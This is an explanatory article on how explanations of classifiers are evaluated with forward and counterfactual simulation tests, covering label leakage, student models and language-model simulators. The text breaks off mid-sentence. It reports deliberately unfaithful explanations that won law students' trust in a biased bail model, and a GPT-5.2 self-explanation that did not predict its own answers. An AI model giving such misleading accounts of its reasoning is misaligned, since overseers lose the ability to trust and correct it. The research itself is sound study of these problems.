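# Selective rationales and counterfactual examples, and the forward and counterfactual simulation tests that judge them

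## Judging an explanation by what it lets someone predict

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a film review "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of fitted numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers about why a particular review was labelled negative. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, therefore build methods that explain individual predictions. An explanation may be a few highlighted words, a set of scores, a rule or an altered text, and it is meant to show what the output depended on.

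One way to judge such an explanation is to give it to someone and see how well they can then predict the model's behaviour. The simulator is the person who makes the predictions, or a program standing in for that person. The explained model is the model whose behaviour the simulator tries to predict, and simulatability is how well the simulator predicts it.

A review in the IMDB collection begins, "If you haven't seen this, it's terrible. It is pure trash." Suppose a classifier labels the review negative. A *selective rationale* is a subset of the input's words that the model chooses and uses as the only basis for its prediction. Here it might be "terrible" and "pure trash". The part of the model that outputs the label never receives the other words, including the reviewer's remark that the film still haunts them 17 years later.

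A *counterfactual example* is an edited version of the input that gets a different label. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) shows two machine-made edits of this same review. An editing program called MiCE changed the opening to "If you haven't seen this, it's a great movie" and dropped the line about trash. The version produced by the paper's own program, also called CREST, describes the film as very funny and worth seeing. Both versions now recommend the film, but they keep the review's closing words, which say that it has left the viewer "still screwed up" after 17 years.

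Treviso and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation complementary and link them to two prediction tests that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had described six years earlier.

### Why anyone wanted a measurable test

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticised how their field evaluated interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few terms or lists of rules, and then optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

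They did not think this was silly. People are the right judges of whether people can understand something. But the notion leaves ordinary comparative questions unanswered, such as whether all the models in an "interpretable" class are equally interpretable, or whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each input with a few stored examples.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed when a problem is incomplete, meaning that someone cannot write down everything they want from the system. Many systems don't need explanations. A postal-code sorter, for example, can do without them because its errors do little harm or because long use has already shown that it works. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. An engineer can put a number on the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position. But if a clinical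 system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will take the drugs, error bars cannot account for what its objective leaves out. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier, arguing that people ask for interpretations when accuracy on test data fails to capture the real consequences of deployment.

If people have to rely on an explanation in place of checks that nobody managed to formalise, a bad explanation does harm because it falsely reassures them where they have no other check. The explanation itself therefore needs testing.

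### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests by how close they come to real use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a method with real users doing the real task. If the method is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher measures whether they do better. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help them. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive.

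*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. It suits general questions about explanation quality, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a formal property as a proxy, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy, but they also allowed it when a method was immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

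Most papers on explanation methods report no user study. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws together eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and finds that evaluation relies heavily on functionally grounded proxies. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers with the relevant keywords and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a human study. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The two percentages of user studies are not directly comparable, because the first count covers a much larger set of papers collected by keyword, and the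 second leaves out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people with direct experience of these methods, and 44% said that one challenge was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

### Three tasks for people, two of them about prediction

Within the human-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three example experiments.

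- In *binary forced choice*, people compare two explanations and "must choose the one that they find of higher quality".
- In *forward simulation*, people see an input together with an explanation and have to work out what the model outputs, "regardless of the true output".
- In *counterfactual simulation*, people get an explanation, an input and an output, and say "what must be changed to change the method's prediction to a desired output". The definition also admits "related variants", and the commonest one has someone else change the input while the simulator predicts the new output.

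Forced choice measures which explanations people like, which is a poor guide to which ones help them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected users' ratings of explanations alongside their scores on prediction tests, and did not find that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped. Simulation tasks score people's predictions against the model's actual output.

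A simulator's answer is scored against the model's actual output, even when that output is wrong. If a classifier labels a scathing review positive, the correct answer in a simulation test is "positive", and a simulator who answers "negative" has failed. The test measures how well the simulator knows the model, and a simulator can't predict the model's mistakes from knowledge of films alone. A simulator who ignores the explanation and always gives the true label will agree with a 90% accurate classifier 90% of the time. To keep this strategy from scoring well, Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between the model's right and wrong predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict the answer of a "robot" and not to give their own.

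Language models used as simulators make the same mistake. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested several and found that on IMDB reviews their predictions matched the true label nearly 100% of the time, whatever explanations the prompt contained. Predicting the true label scores only about 50% on a sample split evenly between reviews the classifier got right and reviews it got wrong. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier did not fix this and generally lowered the scores.

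### A classifier small enough to print

Real classifiers are too big to check by hand, so a toy one is useful. Its input is whether each of the words "great", "acting" and "moving" occurs in a review. It outputs "positive" if "moving" occurs, or if "great" and "acting" both occur, and "negative" otherwise. It labels five of the eight possible inputs positive and three negative.

| "great" | "acting" | "moving" | Output |
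|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | negative |
| yes | no | no | negative |
| no | yes | no | negative |
| yes | yes | no | positive |
| no | no | yes | positive |
| yes | no | yes | positive |
| no | yes | yes | positive |
| yes | yes | yes | positive |

The table has no column for the reviewer's opinion. "Great sets, but the acting is dreadful" contains "great" and "acting", so the output is positive, and a good simulator answers "positive". The output and the simulator's answer are also positive for "I kept moving towards the exit".

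The table also shows that a prediction score can overstate how well someone understands the rule. Someone who knows nothing about the rule and always answers "positive" gets five of the eight inputs right. Someone who believes that only "moving" matters gets seven right, missing only the input where "great" and "acting" occur without it. If a tester's sample left out that input, this person would get a perfect score.

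If we know which features are enough to fix this classifier's output and which changes can alter it, we can deduce what a selective rationale and a counterfactual example each show about the classifier.

### Predictive, faithful, plausible

Two other standards, plausibility and faithfulness, compete with simulatability, and the literature often conflates the three. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions, in which plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper illustrates the difference with a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. These will sound right because the generator learned from explanations that did, but nothing guarantees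 that they have any connection to what the model did.

A plausible explanation can also fail to predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should carry straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. This principle is plausible, and it implies that swapping the men and the women should not change the answer. After the swap, however, GPT-5.2 answered that the car should swerve. All five models used as simulators had read the explanation and failed to predict this answer.

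It is more worrying when an unfaithful explanation predicts well. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then explained it with if-then rules that mentioned neither and instead cited prior jail terms and missed court dates, which the classifier did not use. The rules matched the classifier's output on 98.2% of held-out cases. The researchers showed law students either the classifier itself or one of three explanations, including these rules, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 88% said yes, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the classifier. Only 41 students took part across the four groups, so the percentages are imprecise, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

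The trick works because features are correlated. In the simplest version of the proof, two features always have equal values in the data. The classifier outputs 1 when the second feature is at least zero, and the explanation predicts 1 when the first is at least zero, so they agree on every case the data can produce. But if someone changes only the second feature, the classifier's output can change while the explanation's prediction stays the same. A forward simulation test on ordinary cases would therefore give this explanation a perfect score, whereas a counterfactual test that breaks the correlation could reveal the mismatch. This is a first reason to think that the two tests measure different things.

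The more familiar problem is an explanation that is faithful but doesn't let a reader predict the model's output. In Lipton's older and stricter sense of "simulatability", a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A printout of a very deep decision tree can describe the model completely and accurately, but a reader may still be unable to predict the output from it. Lipton therefore denies that decision trees, rule lists or linear models are intrinsically interpretable.

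Researchers disagree about how distinct simulatability is from faithfulness. Poché and colleagues contrast them, treating faithfulness as an internal property of the explanation and simulatability as its usefulness to a recipient. Hong and Roth treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness evaluation should exclude human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Because nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly and compare an explanation with it, researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the measurement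 of faithfulness as an open validation problem.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a reasoning process. One program could implement the three-word classifier with the rule given above, and another could look up the eight answers in a stored list. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Someone who accepts this assumption will call the rule a faithful explanation of both programs, but someone who wants to know which computation actually ran will call it faithful only to the first. No prediction test can settle this disagreement, because the two programs give the same output on all eight inputs.

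## Forward simulation: predicting the model's output on a new input

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a form of forward simulation in which the simulator sees an input and an explanation of that input, then predicts the model's output. The score is the share of correct predictions.

An explanation often reveals the output that the simulator is supposed to predict. LIME, a well-known feature attribution method, fits a small linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input and lists the features with the largest weights. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal gave to people listed five features with their weights, the sum of the weights and the predicted output, so a simulator could simply copy the output. A selective rationale is less explicit, but anyone who sees "terrible" and "pure trash" will correctly answer "negative" without having learned how the classifier treats any other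 review.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe an extreme case in which an explanation highlights the first word of a text whenever the output is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1. A simulator who has worked out this code scores 100%, although the highlighted words have nothing to do with the classification. This is called label leakage, which means that the explanation gives away the answer without conveying how the model works. Explanations that aren't designed as a code also leak the answer, because the words behind a negative verdict tend to be negative. A high score on the original test therefore can't distinguish a good explanation from a code.

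### Four rules and the errors they prevent

Hase and Bansal's version of the test has four phases. Participants first study 16 examples, each with its true label and the classifier's prediction but no explanation. Then, without the examples in view, they predict the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations. Finally, they predict the outputs on the same new inputs again. The test measures the change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction. The procedure follows four design rules that no earlier study had combined.

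Participants never see explanations of the inputs they are tested on, so an explanation can't reveal the answer. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for both explanation and testing. Separating them also makes the test much harder, because participants have to remember why the classifier labeled one film review negative and apply that to a review of a different film. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they found this difficult.

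The test first measures how well people predict the model's output without explanations, because they can predict a lot from the examples alone and from their own sense of what a positive review looks like. A tester who reported only the accuracy with explanations would credit the explanations with all of it. Hase and Bansal conclude that any improvement in the second round, when participants have explanations, must come from the explanations. That is slightly too strong, since by then participants have also studied the examples twice and seen the test inputs once before. A second group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

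The test contains equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so someone who always gives the true label will match the model's output only half the time. This balance also makes the sample unlike ordinary use. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a user would normally see errors in about a fifth of its outputs, but errors made up half of the test.

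Participants must answer every item, which matters most for explanations that cover only some inputs. Anchor, another method in the study, produces rules of the form "if these words occur, the output is almost certainly positive", which don't apply to inputs without those words. For the three-word classifier from the previous section, the rule "if 'moving' occurs, the output is positive" covers four of the eight possible inputs. A simulator who may skip the other four gets a perfect score, while one who must answer them and guesses by coin toss can expect to get six of the eight right.

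### From accuracy to simulation gain

Simulation gain is the simulator's accuracy with explanations minus its baseline accuracy without them. If simulators get 75% of the items right without explanations and 81% with them, the gain is 0.81 − 0.75 = 0.06.

Six points may look small, but only 25 points were left to gain. The normalised gain divides by this remaining room:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} = \frac{0.81 - 0.75}{1 - 0.75} = 0.24$$

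The explanations removed 24% of the errors that simulators made without them. Stating the gain as a share of the original errors makes it easier to compare explained models that differ in how predictable they already were. Mayne and colleagues report their results for current language models this way.

The division also magnifies noise when the baseline is high. If a simulator gets 19 of 20 items right without explanations, one more correct answer with them moves the normalised gain from 0 to 1, and one fewer moves it to −1. To interpret the gain, readers also need the two raw accuracies and the number of items.

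Both kinds of gain are net figures, so they can hide harm on some items when explanations help on others. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, give an example of help and one of harm. They had one language model, the simulator, predict how another would answer questions about a passage. For a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, the simulator first predicted a date. After receiving an explanation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it switched to "no answer", which matched the explained model's output. On another question, the simulator had correctly predicted the name El Temür, but an explanation led it to change this to "no answer".

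### Student models

Experiments on people are slow, expensive and small, so researchers have used programs as simulators instead. The simplest is a student model, which learns to reproduce the explained model's outputs.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an explanation as a message. An explainer picks some words from a text and passes them on, stripped of their order, to a linear classifier. This student never sees the text itself. From the words alone it has to output the same label as the explained model. The score, which Treviso and Martins call the communication success rate, is the share of texts on which it manages this:

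$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\,C(x_n) = L(m_n)\,\big]$$

Here $C(x_n)$ is the explained model's output on text $x_n$, $m_n$ is the message, $L(m_n)$ is the student's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Treviso and Martins deliberately kept the student simple because a powerful student might do well even with bad explanations.

On IMDB reviews, the student agreed with the explained model 93% of the time when the message held the ten words with the highest attention (the internal weights the model uses to combine words). Agreement was 86% with ten words chosen by a gradient method, which picks the words where a small change would most affect the output, and 67% with ten random words. On AG News, where the task is to name the topic of a news story, agreement was 98% with the attention method and 92% with ten random words, because almost any ten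 words from a sports report show that it is about sport. The success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the score for random words.

Success rates rose as messages included more words, and then fell. When the message is the whole text, the student is just another classifier, with no information about which words mattered to the explained model.

Leakage is a serious problem for this design, because the explainer may have access to the prediction when it picks the words. Treviso and Martins faced this problem when they trained an explainer and a student together to maximise the success rate. To keep the pair from developing a code, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the prediction from the explainer most of the time. On IMDB, with messages averaging 2.7 words, the linear student matched the explained model on 98.5% of a 200-review sample, and people who saw the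 same words matched it on 96.75%. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the linear student reached 93.5% but people reached only 58%. People had reached between 66% and 73% with words from three ordinary methods applied to the same classifier. The trained pair had probably found a way of communicating that people couldn't understand, despite the precautions.

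Pruthi and colleagues address the leakage problem by keeping explanations out of the test. They compare their set-up to university admissions, where an applicant can study past applications and the committee's decisions on them. If the committee also explained those decisions, the explanations would be useful to the extent that they helped her predict its decisions on later applications, which come without explanations. In the automated version, a student model trains on inputs and the explained model's outputs, once with explanations and once without. Both versions then predict the explained model's outputs on new inputs without explanations, and the difference in their accuracy is the value of the explanations.

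One remaining loophole is that an "explanation" listing all the explained model's weights would let the student copy the model and score 100%. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by accepting only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and by using students with a different architecture from the explained model. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) describes a further requirement that the student be limited in some way, such as by a smaller network or less training data. Otherwise, the student might learn everything from the model's outputs alone, and the explanations would add nothing.

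How much explanations help depends on how the student uses them. Pruthi and colleagues first tried highlights that people had marked in film reviews, with human labels as the outputs to predict. After training on 600 reviews without highlights, the student got 75.5% right. When training pushed its attention towards the highlighted words, it got 81.5%. When it instead had to predict the highlights as a second task, it got 75.2%, no better than without them. With 1,200 reviews, the attention method's advantage shrank to 2.9 points.

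Pruthi and colleagues then compared seven attribution methods, which disagree so much that the choice among them matters. In a sentiment task, the top 10% of words chosen by LIME overlapped with those chosen by the other six methods by 11% to 16%, compared with 10% for random picks. Students learned most from attention weights and from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They learned least from LIME and plain gradients. The rankings of the methods agreed moderately or strongly across different students.

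### Correcting for leakage after the fact

Free-text rationales leak even more than highlighted words. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 97% of the time for SNLI pairs and about 85% of the time for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer usually points to the answer. They show the explanation of the tested input and correct the score for leakage afterwards.

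Their simulator is a language model, T5, which they trained to predict the explained model's outputs. It makes three predictions for each item: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If it gets the output right from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is the simulation gain within the leaking items averaged with the gain within the others:

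$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is leaking and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of items in each group. The term $\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i]$ is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the output $\hat y_i$ from the input $x_i$ and the explanation $\hat e_i$. The last term is defined the same way, except that the simulator sees only the input.

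Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy on their items by 10 points, while the other ten mislead the simulator and lower accuracy on their items by 20 points. The plain gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (10 − 20)/2 = −5 points.

The correction changes real rankings in the same way. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was 92.3% accurate with explanations from a system that produced its answers and explanations jointly, and 90.1% accurate with human-written explanations. But the system's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, while the human explanations had an LAS of 14.7.

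However, LAS does not remove leakage from the score. In the leaking group, the simulator will nearly always be right when it has the explanation, so the gain there mostly reflects how often it was wrong without one. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation includes "you are likely to be exhausted", the answer is "exhaustion", and the item scores the maximum of 1. Also, if 97% of the explanations for SNLI leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

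Hase and colleagues compared T5's predictions with their own. Three of them acted as simulators on 600 items, giving 1,800 answers in total. Their leakage results correlated fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their item-level LAS scores correlated only weakly (0.29). Many explanations that led T5 to wrong predictions did not mislead them, and they could often predict an output from the input alone when T5 could not. They also had crowd workers rate the explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

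### Whether programs rank explanations as people do

A researcher may only need a program to pick out the explanations worth testing on people, not to imitate people item by item. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed this kind of screening, called SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The researcher trains a program, the agent, on exactly the information that participants in a planned study would see. Before the study begins, the researcher drops the explanations that don't help the agent.

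Chen and colleagues tested the idea by giving agents a forward simulation task on census records. The model being explained predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared the agents' accuracy with the human results from Hase and Bansal.

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
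| Anchor | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order is the same in every column, but this is weaker support than it looks. The agent saw the explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict. LIME's weights roughly add up to the classifier's output, so the agent probably scored 100% by learning to add the weights. The human column pools Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests, and in the forward test people had no explanation of the tested input. The difference between Anchor and no explanation was also not statistically significant among the human participants, so the human figures establish only that LIME beat no explanation.

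The timing of the explanations may also be why LIME ranks first here and near the bottom in the study by Pruthi and colleagues, whose students had no explanations at test time. But one study used text and the other used tables, so comparing them can't show whether timing is the reason.

A better check came from Chen and colleagues' own user study, in which agents and people saw the same material. Both had to say whether someone had filled gaps in a model's training data with the average value. Given explanations by SHAP, another attribution method, of 1,000 predictions, the agents got 100% right and people 67%. With LIME, the agents got 76% and people 48%. There were 20 participants for each kind of explanation. The agents' results again ranked the methods in the same order as people's, but the agents' accuracy was about 30 points higher. Chen and colleagues warn against using agents' accuracy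 to predict people's, and advise researchers to trust only large differences between explanations.

### Language models as simulators

A student model starts with no information about film reviews or census records, and researchers have to train a new one for every explanation method. A large language model can answer without this training, using the same instructions and examples that a human participant would get. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used GPT-4o-mini this way to run more than 23,000 experimental settings for around seven dollars.

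The explanations being compared were concept-based. Such a method identifies recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, describes each pattern by the words that trigger it most strongly, and reports how much each pattern contributed to a prediction. For example, a pattern described by the words "teeth" and "dentistry" might count in favour of the class "dentist".

The ConSim test has three phases. The simulator first gets a description of the task and, in some settings, of which concepts matter for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the explained model's predictions, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicts the model's output on 20 new texts without explanations. The explained model was wrong on half of the 40 texts. This design follows Hase and Bansal's rules.

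Scores from different datasets and models aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues ranked the methods within each setting and then combined the rankings. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below prompts with no explanation. The rankings were similar in a smaller set of experiments with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5.

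When the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was given the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to its score. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was simply classifying the texts itself, so they added settings that replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator then had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations, and in those settings the explanations clearly improved its score. Poché and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

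### What the 2026 replication found

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer simulators and more datasets, and extended it to feature attributions and free-text rationales. They recovered the broad ranking from 2025 but found that it measured something other than what they had hoped.

The most telling prompt contained only the task description and the class names. The simulator saw no examples, no predictions by the explained model and no explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The items were balanced so that the explained model was right on half of them, which means that a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score only 0.5. To score above 0.7, the simulator must have repeated at least 40% of the model's errors. Probably some texts lead any classifier to the same mistake, and some true labels are themselves doubtful. Balancing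 by correctness therefore doesn't protect a test against simulators that make the same mistakes as the explained model.

Explanations did little to raise the simulators' scores. With three of the four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4), concept-based explanations generally raised the score by one to three points. Feature attributions gave a significant gain only with Qwen, and free-text rationales gave no reliable gain with any of the three. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. Simulators gave the same answer across the different prompts on 77% to 90% of items.

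The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. In one test, the explained model had to decide from a short biography whether a person was a dentist, physician or surgeon. With a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the model's activity into many rarely active patterns, words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" described the main concept for "dentist". With SVD, the words "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty" described a concept that counted against that class. The first description is obviously more helpful, yet the average score was 0.712 with both methods.

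Poché and colleagues' interpretation, which they call the shortcut hypothesis, is that the simulator predicts mainly from its own knowledge of the task and the explanations change its predictions only slightly. They point out that this doesn't prove simulators ignore explanations. The gains from explanations were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator had more trouble classifying the texts on its own.

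Hiding the class names was meant to stop the simulator from classifying the texts itself. The replication's most damaging result was that hiding them rewards an empty explanation. Poché and colleagues deliberately built one whose concepts are just the classes, so it explains the prediction "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". With the real class names visible, it scored 0.002 above no explanation, which is no real difference. With the names hidden, it scored 0.138 above no explanation and beat every genuine method, including the sparse autoencoder by 0.022. The simulator can learn from it that "Class_0" means "surgeon" and use that to classify the texts itself.

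This is label leakage in a new form. Separating explained from tested inputs prevents an explanation from revealing the answer to one item, but the explanation can still reveal what the labels mean, which helps with every item. Genuine explanations can do the same, since "teeth" and "dentistry" identify the hidden class almost as well as "dentist" does. Hiding those words too would not fully solve the problem, according to Poché and colleagues, because synonyms would still identify the class. Much of the separation between methods in the 2025 ranking came from settings with hidden names, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each method names the classes.

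Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for anyone who uses language models as simulators:

- Include more of the explained model's errors than would occur naturally, so that the test depends on how this model behaves and less on the task.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the labels, such as the one that names the class. A method that can't beat it has not shown that it explains anything.
- Use several simulators, report the results for each one, and prefer the more capable models.
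- Repeat the test on enough random samples for stable estimates, and report the size of an effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't already solve.

The replication used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might be better at predicting the classifier's output instead of giving its own answer. But it would also be better at solving the task directly, so the incentive to take that shortcut would remain.

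A large gain in the simulator's accuracy can come from information about the task rather than about the model. Hong and Roth tested for this by using one model's explanations to predict other models' answers. Each explanation was the reasoning a language model wrote before answering a question about a passage, and the simulator, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the answer to a second question about the same passage. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the answers of two other models. The baselines for the three models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about three quarters of the gain came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage and the questions, and that only the remaining six points or so depended on the reasoning having come from Llama.

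## Counterfactual simulation: predicting or producing a change in the output

An explanation can name the wrong one of two perfectly correlated features and still match a model's output on every ordinary input. Researchers use counterfactual simulation to catch such errors, but they have used this name, or a similar one, for three different measurements.

| Measurement | What goes in | Task | Score |
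|---|---|---|---|
| Editing test | An input, its output, an explanation and a target output | The simulator changes the input to reach the target | Share of edited inputs that get the target output |
| Changed-input test | An input, its output, an explanation and an altered input | The simulator predicts the output on the altered input | Share of correct predictions |
| Flip rate | An input and a selective rationale | A program rewrites the words in the rationale | Share of inputs whose prediction changes |

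The three-word classifier labels a review positive if it contains "moving" or both "great" and "acting", and negative otherwise. Suppose a review contains "great" and "acting" but not "moving". In an editing test with "negative" as the target, the simulator succeeds by deleting "great", "acting" or both. In a changed-input test, someone else might delete "great" and add "moving", and the simulator has to predict that the output stays positive. Measuring the flip rate involves no prediction. A program replaces the words in the rationale, here "great" and "acting", with other words, and this review counts as a flip because the output becomes negative.

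### Asking the simulator for an edit

Doshi-Velez and Kim described the editing test in a single sentence and gave no scoring rule. A tester can run the edited input through the explained model and check whether the target output appears, but must also limit the number of changes or penalise large ones. Otherwise, a simulator could replace a negative review with "A wonderful film" and succeed against almost any sentiment classifier without having read the explanation.

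Editing requires inverse reasoning: the simulator starts from the desired output and searches for a nearby input that produces it, instead of working out the output for a given input. The simulator has to know both which words support the current output and what the remaining words will do once those are gone. Someone who has learned only that "moving" makes reviews positive will delete it from a review that also contains "great" and "acting", and the output will stay positive.

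There are also many right answers. A 20-word sentence offers 1,048,575 ways of deleting one or more words, not counting replacements, and many of these may produce the target output. The tester therefore can't prepare an answer key and has to run the model on every response. Two people may both succeed using knowledge of different parts of the model, and there is no obvious success rate for guessing to compare their scores with.

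Hase and Bansal replaced the editing test with one in which people predict the output on ready-made edits, because this was "more scalable than soliciting creative responses". Their version has two possible answers, which they could compute in advance, and they could give everyone working on the same dataset the same items. The new task kept the old name. In their introduction, they attribute the changed-input test to Doshi-Velez and Kim, but they acknowledge in a later section that the original proposal was to have people edit the input.

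Most studies since then have used the changed-input test, which doesn't measure whether the simulator can find a change that alters the output. If a model rejects someone's loan application, that person needs to know what to change, and recognising a change that works is easier than finding one.

### Predicting the output on a changed input

Hase and Bansal ran their test in two rounds. In both, participants saw the same 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label, the classifier's prediction and an altered version, and predicted the classifier's output on the altered version. In the second round, they also saw explanations of the original predictions. They could look at these explanations while answering because explanations of the original predictions didn't give away the output on the altered version. They therefore didn't have to remember anything from a study phase, as they did in the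 forward test.

A program altered each input by generating 10,000 random variants and picking one that received the prediction the researchers needed. In census records, it changed one to three fields. In film reviews, it replaced words, usually no more than five, with words that occur in similar contexts. Half of the altered inputs kept the original prediction, so a participant who always repeated it could expect to score 50%.

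The classifier labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. It also labelled the altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", positive. LIME's explanation of the original label gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one. The altered version kept the positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", which is close in meaning, so a reader could work out that the output would not change. Among participants shown either LIME's explanation or one based on a similar stored example, three of six answers were right before the explanation and five of six after.

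In another item, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the output changed from positive to negative. Anchor's rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" are almost certainly positive, which gives no information about the output once that word is removed. LIME gave all its listed words tiny weights, which suggested that the output would not change. Only 7 of 13 answers across all the explanation methods were right.

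With language models, the altered input is often a new question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even if "no" is the better answer.

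Scoring is harder when the output is free text. A simulator who learns from the explanation that a model's summaries include the key event can infer that a summary of an article on the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the wording. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, suggest showing the simulator the model's real output among fake ones and asking which is real. The fakes would have to be inconsistent with the explanation for it to help the simulator reject them.

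### Counting flips without a simulator

Treviso and colleagues introduced the flip rate in the CREST paper under the name "counterfactual simulability", as an automatic version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's test. It is

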